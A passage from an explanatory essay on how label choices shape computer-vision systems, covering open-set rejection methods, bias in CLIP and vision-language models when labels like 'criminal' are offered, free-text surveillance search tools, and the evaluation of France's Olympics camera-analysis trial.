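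On a dataset called TinyImageNet, the highest-probability rule had an AUROC of 57.7%, and specialized methods reached 78 to 79%. Vaze and colleagues then applied the finding by training the classifier for longer, on more varied versions of the pictures, and with a few other standard improvements. The same simple rule reached 82.7%. Much of the apparent progress in rejecting unknowns might therefore have come from better training in general.

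Their explanation is that better classifiers tend to be better calibrated, meaning that when they assign 70% confidence, they are right about 70% of the time. If low confidence goes with mistakes, it becomes a more useful sign that something is unfamiliar.

The correlation seems to have held up reasonably well. In the COSTARR tests, all four newer networks did better on NINCO than ResNet-50 with the same highest-probability rule, although the measure also rewards correct labels for known pictures, which favours better classifiers. But the paper's full title asks whether a good closed-set classifier is "all you need", and the answer now looks like no. GHOST improved the AUROC on NINCO by 8 percentage points without changing the network. In the GHOST tests, Vaze and colleagues' preferred rule, the highest raw score, had a lower AUROC than the highest probability on all four collections, though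 it did slightly better on FPR95.

Part of the original ImageNet evidence has a flaw as well. According to the COSTARR paper, other researchers found that over 40% of the supposedly unknown ImageNet pictures overlapped with the known categories. The test counts accepting such a picture as a mistake, although the detector may be right. Vaze and colleagues had picked the unknown categories by their distance from the known ones in ImageNet's hierarchy, which comes from WordNet, but categories with separate entries there can still appear in the same photograph.

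### Uncertain is not the same as unknown

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection. Most detectors measure either how unsure a classifier is about which label to choose or how unusual a picture's features are. Both are proxies, in the sense used earlier for labels, for whether the picture belongs to a new category. A detector can therefore flag an unusual picture from a known category, or miss a picture from a new category that resembles a known one.

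A classifier can be uncertain about a picture because several of its labels fit. A photo of a desk may fit "keyboard", "monitor" and "mouse" equally well, and a good classifier should then spread its probability over all three. When Li and colleagues compared ImageNet pictures that had several correct labels with pictures that fit none of the classifier's labels, detectors based on uncertainty separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%.

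A network can also show no uncertainty about an unknown picture. *Learning and the Unknown*, a 2019 survey, made this point with the phrase "uncertain is not unknown". Li and colleagues later tested 14 networks, using four common rules based on the network's final scores. When they set the threshold to accept 95% of the known pictures, the rules also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unknown ones.

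Distance-based methods fail for a different reason. A network is trained only to separate its own categories, so it may not learn the features that would distinguish other things from them. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its features for cats and dogs overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known categories with an AUROC of only 54%, where 50% is chance. Keeping only the most useful features improved the Mahalanobis method by more than 10 percentage points on average, but engineers can't simply choose those features in advance, because which ones were useful depended on what the unknown pictures showed.

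The usual remedies all have problems, according to Li and colleagues:

- Adding an "anything else" category works only if its training examples resemble what turns up later. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It handled bottles and cans well but could not reject hamsters and mice.
- Training a network to be unsure about a large set of outside pictures helped with most new categories. But it cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed, such as distorted pictures.
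- Some methods estimate how unsure the network is about its own parameters. This kind of uncertainty shrinks as the training data grows, but more pictures of buses don't make trams any rarer.
- Larger networks trained on more data do help, though slowly.

There is a mathematical reason why no detector can succeed on known examples alone. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a picture $x$ is unknown are

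$$\frac{P(\text{unknown} \mid x)}{P(\text{known} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{unknown})}{p(x \mid \text{known})} \times \frac{P(\text{unknown})}{P(\text{known})}$$

The training data can help estimate $p(x \mid \text{known})$, the probability of a picture $x$ among the known categories, but someone has to assume what kinds of unknown things the system will meet and how often. A detector that seems to make no such assumption has one hidden in its distance measure or threshold.

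This argument convincingly explains why detectors fail, but "wrong questions" is a little harsh as a judgment of their usefulness. Smoke detectors respond to smoke rather than danger, and people are still right to install them. On OpenImage-O, GHOST rejected almost three quarters of the unknown pictures while wrongly rejecting 5% of the known ones. Li and colleagues also call some of the error "irreducible", which seems too strong. They estimated it by training a simple detector on examples of both known and unknown pictures and measuring its remaining error. That detector could only draw a flat boundary through the network's last set of features, so a more flexible one, or one that used earlier features, might do better.

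### What people still have to decide

Even a perfect detector would depend on human decisions, because "unknown" only means "not on the list". A tram is unknown to software that uses the American vehicle list, but not to software that uses a European one. If the designers put wheelchair users under "pedestrian", a wheelchair user counts as known, and the detector does not flag them even if the software predicts badly how a wheelchair moves. If the designers collected pictures only of people on foot, a wheelchair user might count as unknown.

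Someone also has to choose which mistakes to accept, as with the thresholds described earlier. Suppose a car meets 10,000 objects, of which 100 are unknown, and its detector does as well as GHOST did on NINCO. A threshold that accepts 95% of known objects rejects the other 495, along with 53 unknown ones. Only about one in ten rejected objects is unknown, and the detector gives the remaining 47 unknown objects a known label.

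Whether this is acceptable depends on what the car does next. If it slows down for everything it rejects, it will do so needlessly 495 times, which is annoying and might cause some rear-end collisions. If it treats rejected objects as stationary, as Uber's did, the 495 known objects are in danger too, because the software no longer predicts that they will move. A stricter threshold therefore adds caution if the car slows for rejected objects, but adds danger if it treats them as stationary. Papers on open-set recognition seldom discuss this, because their tests end once the system has labeled an object "unknown".

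A single threshold can also affect some categories much more than others. Rabinowitz and colleagues set thresholds that accepted 10% of the unknown pictures, then counted how many pictures from each known category the system still accepted and labeled correctly. They divided the standard deviation across categories by the average, so 0 would mean that all the categories did equally well. With NINCO, the figure was 0.45 for the highest-probability rule and 0.21 for GHOST. Under the highest-probability rule, categories that the network already classified less accurately lost accuracy much faster than the others as the threshold rose.

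This shows how a rejection rule could be unfair without anyone intending it, but it isn't evidence about how any group of people would fare, because ImageNet's categories are mostly animals and objects. If an automatic gate at a station sent everyone it rejected to a member of staff, people who were harder for it to classify would wait in line more often.

In their ethics statement, Vaze and colleagues worry that a rejection option might make developers complacent about their training data. A company that knows its data contains few wheelchair users may assume the detector will flag them as unknown, but at the rates above it would flag only some of them.

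### Where rejection helps and where it can't

Rejection can protect a person who resembles none of the categories, if the system then responds safely. Herzberg was walking with a bicycle beside her, and Uber's software kept switching between labels. To avoid her, the car needed only to detect that something was moving toward its lane, not to label it correctly.

Uber later changed its software to work more like that. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, so it could predict a path for something it had not identified. Uber also made the software account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and stopped delaying emergency braking. The company told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). That is Uber's own estimate for all the changes together,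 so it doesn't show how much the better treatment of unlabeled objects would have achieved alone.

The men in the three vehicles in Uruzgan had the opposite problem. Suppose a vision model with the label "military-age male" had watched the drone's video, and GHOST or any other open-set method had checked its outputs. A 30-year-old man in one of those vehicles would have looked much like the men in the training pictures, so his features would have been close to the category's average and his score would have been high. The model would have accepted the label, and this would have been correct by the label's own definition.

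A better detector would only have made the model more certain about him. The soldiers did not know whether he was a fighter, and no rejection method is designed to detect that uncertainty, because these methods check whether he resembles the training pictures. A casualty record therefore needs a different "unknown" from the one open-set recognition provides, and someone would have to add it to the label set.

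## When labels are written as free text at the time of use

Adding a label such as "status unknown" to a closed-set classifier requires new pictures, annotators and another round of training. With an open-vocabulary model, the user only has to type the words. The model scores an image against any text it receives, so whoever writes the text chooses the categories. A security guard typing a search now makes that choice, as ten researchers did together for COCO.

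### How CLIP scores a picture against any text

The best-known early model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million internet pictures and their accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To cover many subjects, they looked for text containing any of 500,000 terms. Most were common words and phrases from English Wikipedia, but the list also included every entry in WordNet, the source of ImageNet's strange person categories.

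CLIP consists of two networks. One converts a picture into a list of numbers, and the other converts a text into a list of the same length. In training, the networks received 32,768 pictures and their texts at a time and had to match each picture to its text. Each list can be treated as an arrow in space, and training adjusted both networks until a picture's arrow pointed in nearly the same direction as its text's arrow. Cosine similarity measures this alignment and is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

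To classify a picture with CLIP, the user writes some labels, usually inside a phrase such as "a photo of a bus". CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the picture and each text, multiplies it by a constant, and turns the results into probabilities with softmax, as a closed-set classifier does with its raw scores.

Suppose the constant is 100, the highest value that training allowed, and the picture shows a tram. In this example, which uses invented similarities, the result depends on whether the user thought to include "tram" as a label.

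| Label | Similarity | Share without "tram" | Share with "tram" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.27 | 87.6% | 4.7% |
| Truck | 0.25 | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| Car | 0.22 | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| Tram | 0.30 | – | 94.6% |

Adding the label "tram" corrects the answer without changing the model or the other three similarities. But until someone adds it, CLIP gives "bus" as high a probability as a closed-set classifier might. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) describes essentially the same procedure, so the method is still in use.

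### What happened when OpenAI added "child"

Radford and colleagues tested how much the list of labels matters for pictures of people. They gave CLIP 10,000 photos from FairFace, one of the face datasets that Khan and Fu compared. The list started with 14 labels, for men and women of seven races. The researchers then added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). A photo of a face could not justify any of the added labels, and the researchers wanted to see who would receive them.

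CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of the pictures. It gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of the pictures of men and 9.8% of the pictures of women. The rates also differed widely by race.

| Race label in FairFace | Crime-related | Non-human |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
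| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The results in the non-human column match an old racist insult. The crime column is harder to interpret because its highest figure is for White people. This may be because the labels for White people matched their photos poorly. In a separate test, CLIP identified race correctly for only 58.3% of White faces, compared with 91.3% of all other faces combined. If "White man" is a weak match for a White man's photo, a lower score is enough for "criminal" to be chosen. The percentages show how often a label scored highest on this particular list, so they are a poor measure of how strongly CLIP associates each race with crime.

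The model gave crime-related and non-human labels most often to people aged 20 or under. About 18% of them received a crime-related label and 14% a non-human one. The researchers then added the label "child" and reran the model on the same pictures. This table shows the share of each age group that received any of the seven crime-related or non-human labels.

| Age | Without "child" | With "child" |
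|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Adding the label "child" removed almost nine tenths of the offensive labels given to pictures of children aged 3 to 9. A new label doesn't change how similar a picture is to the other labels, so every picture that lost an offensive label must have been labelled "child" instead. The original list probably had no good match for a six-year-old, because "man" and "woman" describe adults.

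Adding "child" to the list was a limited fix. It changed very little for most adults, though the offensive share among people in their thirties fell by half a percentage point, so CLIP must have labeled at least that share of them "child". The similarity between a boy's photo and "criminal" stayed the same, so anyone who leaves "child" off the next list will get the old result. Removing the seven offensive labels would have brought every figure in the table to zero, so the decision to include them mattered more than the decision to add "child".

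Radford and colleagues included those labels to look for harm, and they describe the experiments as exploratory. But they warn that with CLIP, "any developer can define a class and the model will provide some result". *Evaluating CLIP*, a 2021 follow-up by Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, argues that users need to be taught how to design categories.

Measured accuracy also depends on the list of labels. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on 515 images from surveillance cameras, with at least six captions to choose from. It chose correctly 91.8% of the time. When they added a caption that was nearly right, such as "parking lot with red car" for a lot with a white car, accuracy fell to 51.1%. A vendor could therefore report either figure for the same model, depending on how similar the captions were.

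### Newer models and the option to decline

*Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the recent test most similar to OpenAI's. The test used four datasets with labels for gender, race, age or occupation, and added one of 15 words to the list of labels. Some of the words were insulting ("criminal", "liar"), some flattering ("genius") and some neutral ("person"). CLIP and the three other models tested all showed bias, and one of them tended to label Black faces "liar".

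When the list included the neutral word "person", the models tended to use it more for some groups, including women, than for others. Google's switch avoids this problem because it replaced both "man" and "woman" with "person". But a user who adds "person" to a list that still contains "man" and "woman" may find fewer of the women.

Sun and colleagues also propose learning a correction for each label's score from a small set of labeled pictures. This raised accuracy in 238 of 240 tests. It could work well for a fixed list of labels, but a new word that a user types would have no correction.

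Unlike CLIP, many newer systems read a question along with the picture and write an answer, so they can decline to choose. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) tested eight of these systems, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on 1,505 photos of adult faces. One question asked whether the person was most likely a police officer or a suspect, and another asked whether the person looked more like a criminal or a law-abiding civilian. Both questions also offered "Cannot tell", the correct answer.

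On the nine questions about crime and security, the models answered correctly 60% of the time on average, ranging from 7.0% for Llama-3.2-Vision to 86.4% for GPT-5.2. The differences between groups were mostly small. In questions about roles and status across hiring, law and healthcare, Llama gave an unsupported answer 99% of the time, and its rate varied by only 0.7 percentage points between groups. An audit that only compared groups would have rated it highly, even though it made baseless guesses about people in every group. The answer lists stayed fixed, so *FairLens* can't show how much a different list would have helped.

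A model with no option to decline doesn't always use the worst label. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (Desai, Roy and Chakraborty, 2025) tested five small open models by having them choose an occupation for each of 420 faces from a list of 32 that included "Criminal". The prompt told them to choose "despite the limited context". The paper reports that the models together chose "Criminal" 8 times, and 5 times when they also had to explain their choices. These numbers are too small to compare groups, but one explanation linked a man's turban to "criminal subcultures or gangs".

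Whether a model declines to answer depends partly on how the user asks. *VisionTrap* (2025) gave models questions that nobody could answer from the picture. On one set of pictures, GPT-4o declined 57% of the time when the question came with a list of answers, and 89% when it did not. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) varied the wording of the option to decline. On pictures with thick fog, one small model chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 85% of the questions, but "I don't know" for only 53%. The wording made little difference for two other models, and a fourth chose the longer version on 96% of perfectly clear pictures. Anyone who adds an "unknown" label therefore needs to test its wording on the model they use.

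### Where the associations come from

Readers can look up the instructions that annotators followed for COCO or ImageNet, but nobody defined "criminal" for CLIP, which learned the word from whatever pictures appeared beside it online. OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training data, so researchers study LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labeled people across the whole collection. A detector found 277 million people, and the researchers kept the 200 million who appeared large enough to see. For perceived gender and race, they had three vision-language models label a sample, then trained classifiers on the pictures where the models agreed. They compared the classifiers with two human annotators on 648 images. For race, the classifier agreed with the annotators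 about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.64 versus 0.65). Like other audits, this one had to use disputed racial and gender labels to study how the data represented people.

The researchers then selected every picture whose caption contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in those pictures with the people in the whole collection.

| Perceived group | Change in share among crime-related captions |
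|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

An increase of 206% means that a group making up 2% of the collection would make up about 6% of the pictures with crime words. A caption with a crime word counts even if the person pictured is a detective, a victim or an actor. This makes the figures weaker evidence of how the web portrays people, but CLIP's training does not separate these cases either.

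To test whether models learn such patterns, Girrbach and colleagues took thousands of words for social roles, such as "sailor", and calculated the share of women in pictures whose captions used each word. They compared this with how much more closely CLIP matched the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. A straight-line fit accounted for about 60 to 70% of the variation in the model's gender bias. This is strong evidence of a link, but a correlation doesn't prove that the captions caused the bias. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who weren't White.

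The race figures also differ from those in OpenAI's experiment, in which White faces received crime-related labels most often. The two studies' different training data could explain the mismatch, but it also fits the idea that the other labels on the list affect who gets labeled a "criminal".

More data doesn't seem to solve the problem. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reran OpenAI's experiment on pairs of models with the same design, one trained on LAION-400M and the other on two billion image-text pairs. It used photos of people who had consented, been paid and stated their own race and gender. Girrbach and colleagues, summarizing related research by Birhane and colleagues, report that the larger collection increased bias and that larger datasets can amplify stereotypes such as labeling Black and Latino men "criminal".

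### Typed categories in camera systems

Companies now sell this kind of search to police forces, schools, hospitals and shops. Verkada, an American camera company, advertises that customers can type "person wearing a yellow construction hat" instead of choosing from a list of preset attributes. Customers can also write their own alerts in everyday language or start from the company's suggestions. An alert like this serves the same purpose as a trigger at Willesden Green, but a customer can write one without consulting anyone.

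Flock Safety, best known for cameras that read license plates, sells a similar search tool called FreeForm. Its material for hospital security teams lists "suspicious activity" among the things FreeForm can help them investigate. This invites people to use the tool for a category that no camera can observe directly, though it isn't evidence that anyone has typed the phrase into the search box.

According to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, American police have used FreeForm at least hundreds of times to look for particular people. Many of the examples are plain descriptions, such as "person on skateboard", but some searches used disputed categories, naming the person's race or referring to signs of political affiliation. When O'Malley wrote about the London trial, cameras that look for political symbols were only a technical possibility.

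Officers may have an ordinary reason to include race in a search, such as a witness's description of a robber. But the software still has to infer from the picture who counts as Black or Latino, and every passerby it labels that way may appear in the results. Searching for signs of political affiliation is harder to defend, since officers could use it to find people who attended a protest, even if no one there committed a crime.

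Evaluative words are also riskier in a search than in classification, because a search may have no competing labels. A simple search engine based on CLIP ranks pictures by their similarity to one phrase and shows the best matches. If it shows the top 20, a search for "suspicious person" will return 20 people even on a day when nobody did anything wrong. A minimum score could reduce this, but someone would have to choose it. When Radford and colleagues used CLIP to label photos of members of Congress, a threshold of 4% left mostly labels like "lawmaker". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

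### Definitions inside the prompt

A user can also give a model a whole set of written definitions. For example, a website can write a policy on which pictures it forbids, and an image-safety classifier can read that policy together with each picture. The website can then change its rules by editing the policy, without training a new model.

*Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025) shows how easily meanings shift when people write labels as free text. Its prompt asks the model to choose one of the 13 events from UCF-Crime or "Normal", each given with a short definition. The dataset's own definition of abuse covered animals but left out men who are not old. The prompt defines abuse as a "person being abused or assaulted by another individual". This is an improvement in that it includes all men, but it leaves out animals and overlaps with "Assault", another option on the list.

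If a model is scored against the dataset's original labels, a clip of someone beating a dog still counts as "abuse" even though the definition in the prompt no longer covers it, so a model that follows the prompt would be marked wrong. The same could happen if a website rewrites its policy but keeps testing its classifier on pictures that people labeled under the old one.

More careful wording can also make a model less accurate. Tang and Jacob (2025), in *Language as a Label*, had several models sort 285 photos of people into sitting, standing, and walking or running. Replacing simple labels with more detailed descriptions lowered the accuracy of MetaCLIP 2, one of the best models, from 68.8% to 55.1%, though a weaker model improved on the ambiguous poses. The dataset is small, but the result suggests that defining a vague label may lower a model's accuracy even when the definition helps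 a human annotator.

### Easier to correct, easier to misuse

Free-text labels are easier to change than fixed lists. ImageNet's curators needed a long review to repair their categories, while OpenAI's researchers eliminated most of the offensive labels for young children by adding a word. A station could in principle replace "aggression" with "person with raised arms", or add "person using a wheelchair" to its counts, the same day someone complained. The new label would still need testing. In 2021, CLIP did little better than chance at detecting small details in surveillance images, such as a person standing in the corner.

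The same ease lets people use categories that no committee would approve. Radford and colleagues give the example of asking a model to pick out shoplifters in a department store, a task they think AI may be unfit for. A label can even be someone's name. When the researchers gave CLIP photos of celebrities, it chose the right name 59.2% of the time from a list of 100 and 43.3% of the time from a list of 1,000, though nobody had trained it to recognize faces.

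Free text also makes it harder for outsiders to object. They could criticize TfL's triggers and the events in the French decree because both existed as written lists. With free text, there may be no list until people start typing, and afterwards it exists only in the search history, if the system keeps one. Testing in advance can't make up for the missing list, because nobody can try every phrase, and results for one set of phrases may not hold for another. Updating the model can also change which people match the same phrase.

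### What a log would have to contain

Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* says the product comes with moderation tools, access controls, search history and audit logs. Such records can work. 404 Media was able to report on the searches for people because it had data showing what officers typed. But the phrase alone is not enough to reconstruct what the system did. A useful log would also include:

- every other label on the list, since adding "child" changed the result for "criminal";
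- the version of the model and any hidden text the vendor wraps around the user's words;
- the threshold or the number of results shown;
- the cameras and hours covered, the user's name and the reason for the search;
- which results the user opened and what happened to the people in them.

Limits on wording are harder to design. A filter that blocks "criminal" and "suspicious" would catch careless users, but "man who doesn't belong here" would get past it. Blocking racial terms would prevent some legitimate searches for a suspect and still allow a search for turbans. Filters are probably worth having for the most obvious cases, as long as nobody treats passing the filter as approval.

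Separating searches from alerts seems more promising. An investigator looking for one person after a robbery needs flexible wording, and requiring a case number and logging the search may be a sufficient check. An alert keeps running and affects everyone who walks past, so its wording deserves the same scrutiny as a fixed trigger. A transport operator could let staff word searches freely but limit alerts to a short public list of phrases, each tested first on the operator's own cameras.

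Somebody outside the organization also has to be able to see the records. Publishing them in full could expose an investigation or identify a victim. After a few months' delay, a police force could instead publish the phrases and how often officers used each one, leaving out any that identify a person. Residents would then at least know which categories the police had been using.

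## Testing whether the fault lies in the model or in the category

Publishing a list of labels lets outsiders object to them, but the list doesn't show whether a useless alert is the fault of the software or the category. France has unusually good evidence on this because it set a camera system's labels by law and then had a committee evaluate the results.

In May 2023, ahead of the Paris Olympics, the French parliament authorized a trial of software that analyzes live camera footage. The law allowed it only at sports, leisure and cultural events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or other serious threats to people's safety, and on the public transport serving them. A decree that August listed the eight things the software could look for:

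- abandoned objects;
- the presence or use of weapons;
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way;
- a person or vehicle in a prohibited or sensitive area;
- a person on the ground after a fall;
- crowd movements;
- too many people in one place;
- outbreaks of fire.

The list came from a national risk analysis, according to the official evaluation of the trial, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The Olympic intelligence center, with help from 25 public and private bodies, ranked threats to the Games by likelihood and consequences. It placed lone gunmen, abandoned objects, intruders and dangerously dense crowds among the most serious. Abandoned objects were a concern partly because officials may have to call out a bomb disposal team even for a harmless bag, which can delay thousands of spectators.

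The list was fixed by decree and excluded much of what staff wanted. Employees of RATP, the Paris transit operator, asked for alerts about fights and unlicensed street vendors. Camera operators at the rail company SNCF wanted to detect vandalism and violence and to search for particular people. The software could report an abandoned bag but not look for its owner, and the law also banned facial recognition and other biometric identification. After fiber-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes were damaged three nights in a row, the Paris police considered using the software to detect anyone who approached. This didn't strictly fit the law, and the paperwork would have taken too long, so officers watched the footage themselves and found that a marten had caused the damage.

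The decree fixed the labels in law but let the organizations running the cameras decide most of what those labels meant. For "too many people", they often chose a high threshold, such as a group of more than ten people packed at over five per square meter. RATP set the speed for "crowd movements" so high that it received no such alert during the Olympics.

### Two kinds of false alarm

The Comité d'évaluation distinguishes technical from operational false positives. A technical false positive is a mistake by the software, such as labeling a puddle an abandoned object. An operational false positive is an alert that matches the settings but is of no interest to the operator, such as one about an authorized worker on the tracks.

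This is close to the difference between a model error, where the output is wrong by the label's definition, and a category error, where the output fits the definition but is wrong for the label's purpose. More training might teach the software to ignore puddles, but it would only make the software better at finding workers on the tracks. To prevent alerts about them, someone has to change the label or the rule for when it raises an alert.

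An evaluator needs a written definition to sort a bad alert into one of these groups, because the same alert can fall into either. Suppose a suitcase appears alone on camera for a minute while its owner waits just out of view. If "abandoned" means nobody is visible beside the object, the software was right and the definition is poor. If it means the owner has left, the software was wrong, although no model could have detected the owner from that camera. The committee thought that the software had arguably worked correctly in such a case, and that having an operator check did no harm.

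The ban on identifying people also affected what "abandoned" could mean. The software could not tell an owner from a stranger, so it sometimes missed a forgotten bag when somebody else came near it. It worked best when the space around the bag was empty, which is unusual in a busy station. There are good reasons for the ban, but it forced the designers to use a weaker proxy for abandonment.

Some false alarms came from how staff had set up the cameras. They drew zones on a flat picture, so a person standing safely on a platform could appear to have their head and chest over the tracks, and the software would report an intrusion. Redrawing the zone could fix this without a new model or label. An evaluator should rule out such problems first because they are usually the easiest to fix.

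### What the station figures show

During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 abandoned-object alerts. Of these, 168 were wrong, mostly because the software classified station furniture (94 alerts) or things like puddles and reflections (35) as abandoned objects. The other 102 fit the definition of an abandoned object, but 81 of them were for maintenance items such as cleaning equipment, and only 21 were relevant.

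Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. By the label's definition it was 102 out of 270, or 38%. By the label's purpose it was 21 out of 270, or 8%. The second figure is the product of two others:

$$\frac{21}{270} = \frac{102}{270} \times \frac{21}{102}$$

The first fraction on the right, 38%, measures how often the model applied the label correctly. The second, 21%, measures how often a correctly applied label served its purpose. SNCF needed to fix both the model and the category. If engineers had eliminated all 168 mistakes and left the category alone, 102 alerts would have remained, and about four in five would still have been useless. If they had excluded maintenance items and left the model alone, 189 alerts would have remained, of which 11% were relevant.

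SNCF's staff had already worked out a better category. They considered an object worth checking if its contents were hidden, like those of a suitcase or an opaque garbage bag, or if it was dangerous in itself, like a gas cylinder. A bucket or a broom didn't qualify. This rule is nearly as easy to apply to the footage as "abandoned object", and it is much closer to what bomb disposal teams worry about.

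At RATP, the gap between definition and purpose was even larger.

| Alerts during the Olympics | Correct | Wrong | Mattered | Precision by definition | Precision by purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNCF, abandoned objects | 102 | 168 | 21 | 38% | 8% |
| RATP, intrusions | 1,222 | 324 | 11 | 79% | 0.7% |
| RATP, abandoned objects | 42 | 151 | 2 | 22% | 1.0% |
| RATP, too many people | 305 | 41 | 1 | 88% | 0.3% |

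The label "too many people" has the highest precision when measured against its definition but the lowest when measured against its purpose. A buyer who compared products on technical accuracy alone would have chosen the label that was least useful in practice.

The two companies' figures in the last column are not comparable, though. SNCF staff judged whether an object was relevant, whereas RATP seems to have counted an alert as mattering if the operators passed it on to the security control room. RATP also explained that its stations were full of security teams during the Games, and that these teams were often already dealing with the problem. In an ordinary week, more of the same 1,222 intrusions might have mattered. The 0.7% therefore partly reflects how many staff were on duty, not just a fault in the category.

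A precision of 0.7% can also be acceptable. By the earlier rule for weighing mistakes, checking every intrusion alert is worthwhile if missing an important one is at least 140 times as bad as a needless check. Missing a person on the tracks probably is that bad. During the trial, one SNCF alert led to a person being found on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord, who had been crawling under a locomotive. One SNCF camera operator told the Comité d'évaluation that false alerts were no bother, since the reason was always clear.

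The results at the Cannes film festival, where the city used another company's software, are harder to excuse. The software raised 37,194 alerts in 13 days. Police handled 25,639 of them, and none of those required sending anyone out. Officers called the system discouraging, though they were much more positive after later trials with better settings.

Some of the official figures also contradict each other. The committee's report says that more than 80% of SNCF's 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct. For this to be true, given the results for abandoned objects, at least 685 of the intrusion alerts would have had to be correct. Yet the report counts only 660 correct intrusion alerts across all six of SNCF's deployments. Perhaps someone counted operational false positives differently for the two figures, which would be a good reason to publish both kinds of false positive separately.

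### People mistaken for objects, and rest mistaken for a fall

The software sometimes labeled people who were sitting or keeping still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects. The Comité d'évaluation considered this more serious than confusing a bench with a bag, but doesn't say how often it happened. This is clearly a model error, because nobody's definition of an object includes a person.

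Both the model and the category were at fault in the case of "a person on the ground after a fall." Only the Paris police and the city of Cannes tried this label, and the results were very poor. In Cannes, the software mistook the sidewalk for a person. The police found that their software confused people with any object of a similar size, so they gave up on the label before putting it to real use. Those were model errors, but the software also couldn't distinguish people who had fallen from people who had chosen to sit or lie down. This was partly the fault of the label, because "after a fall" refers to something that happened earlier. A better model could learn to recognize the fall if the camera filmed it, but if the person was already on the ground when they came into view, the footage may not show whether they fell.

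London's transit operator avoided this problem by using the simpler label "person on floor", but it got alerts about rough sleepers. The French label described more precisely who needed help, but those people were harder to detect, and neither label would let a camera find only the people who need an ambulance.

Cannes was the only place to test weapon detection. At first the software missed some police guns and raised alerts when people stretched out an arm or scratched their nose. Later it detected the rifles of soldiers on patrol, and the city considered this progress. The model had improved, but an alert that a soldier has a rifle is useless, so the new error came from the category. The only weapon alert that officers went to investigate was for a blunt katana that someone had won at a fairground stall.

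### Why missed events were rarely counted

All these figures are based on alerts. An evaluator can check 270 alerts in a few days, but someone has to watch the footage that produced no alert to find out what the software missed. The committee repeatedly asked for checks on a sample of footage, but only some of the organizations did any, and only occasionally. They cited a lack of time and staff.

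SNCF compared the alerts with its own incident reports and found no missed event on the cameras and dates in question. This check is weak because it can find only what somebody reported. When crowds built up at the Gare de Lyon on July 30, 2024, none of the cameras set to detect crowding had a view of the problem, so by the usual way of scoring, the software missed nothing. At a rowing venue east of Paris, the software detected two police patrols entering a closed area. Nobody checked whether there had been others until the committee asked, and there had been none.

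Sampling is also a poor way to find rare events. Suppose reviewers watch $n$ randomly chosen hours of footage without an alert and find no missed events. The highest rate of misses that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the $p$ for which

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so that} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Even after checking 100 hours and finding no missed events, as many as 3% of all hours could still contain one, or 300 hours in a trial with 10,000 hours of footage. The committee therefore suggested staging events, such as leaving a bag or walking into a closed area, and seeing whether the software reacted. This is much more efficient, although people acting out a fall may not fall like someone who is ill.

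High precision can be misleading without a count of misses. SNCF reported 100% precision for dense crowds during the Olympics, based on five alerts. Almost any detector can look precise if its threshold is strict enough, because it then reports only the most obvious cases.

Some misses are also caused by the choice of categories rather than the model. A fight in a metro station is a serious threat to safety, but fights weren't on the decree's list, so the software could miss every one and still get a perfect score. To find such gaps, an evaluator has to start from a record of everything that went wrong in the station and check which events had a label.

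Sorting alerts this way works when somebody can say what the right answer was. Three further tests can help when the right answer is in doubt, or when the list itself may be causing the errors.

### Do informed people agree on the label?

In the first test, people who know the station and what the label is for label the same clips separately, in place of the model. In an example with invented numbers, two of them decide whether each of 100 clips shows an abandoned object that staff should check.

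| | Second person: yes | Second person: no |
|---|---|---|
| First person: yes | 15 | 15 |
| First person: no | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 75 clips, which sounds good. But both say "no" most of the time, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the same way as the statistic that Khan and Fu used for race labels, but for two people. The first person says "yes" to 30% of the clips and the second to 25%. If they answered independently at those rates, their expected agreement would be

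$$P_e = 0.30 \times 0.25 + 0.70 \times 0.75 = 0.60$$

and kappa is

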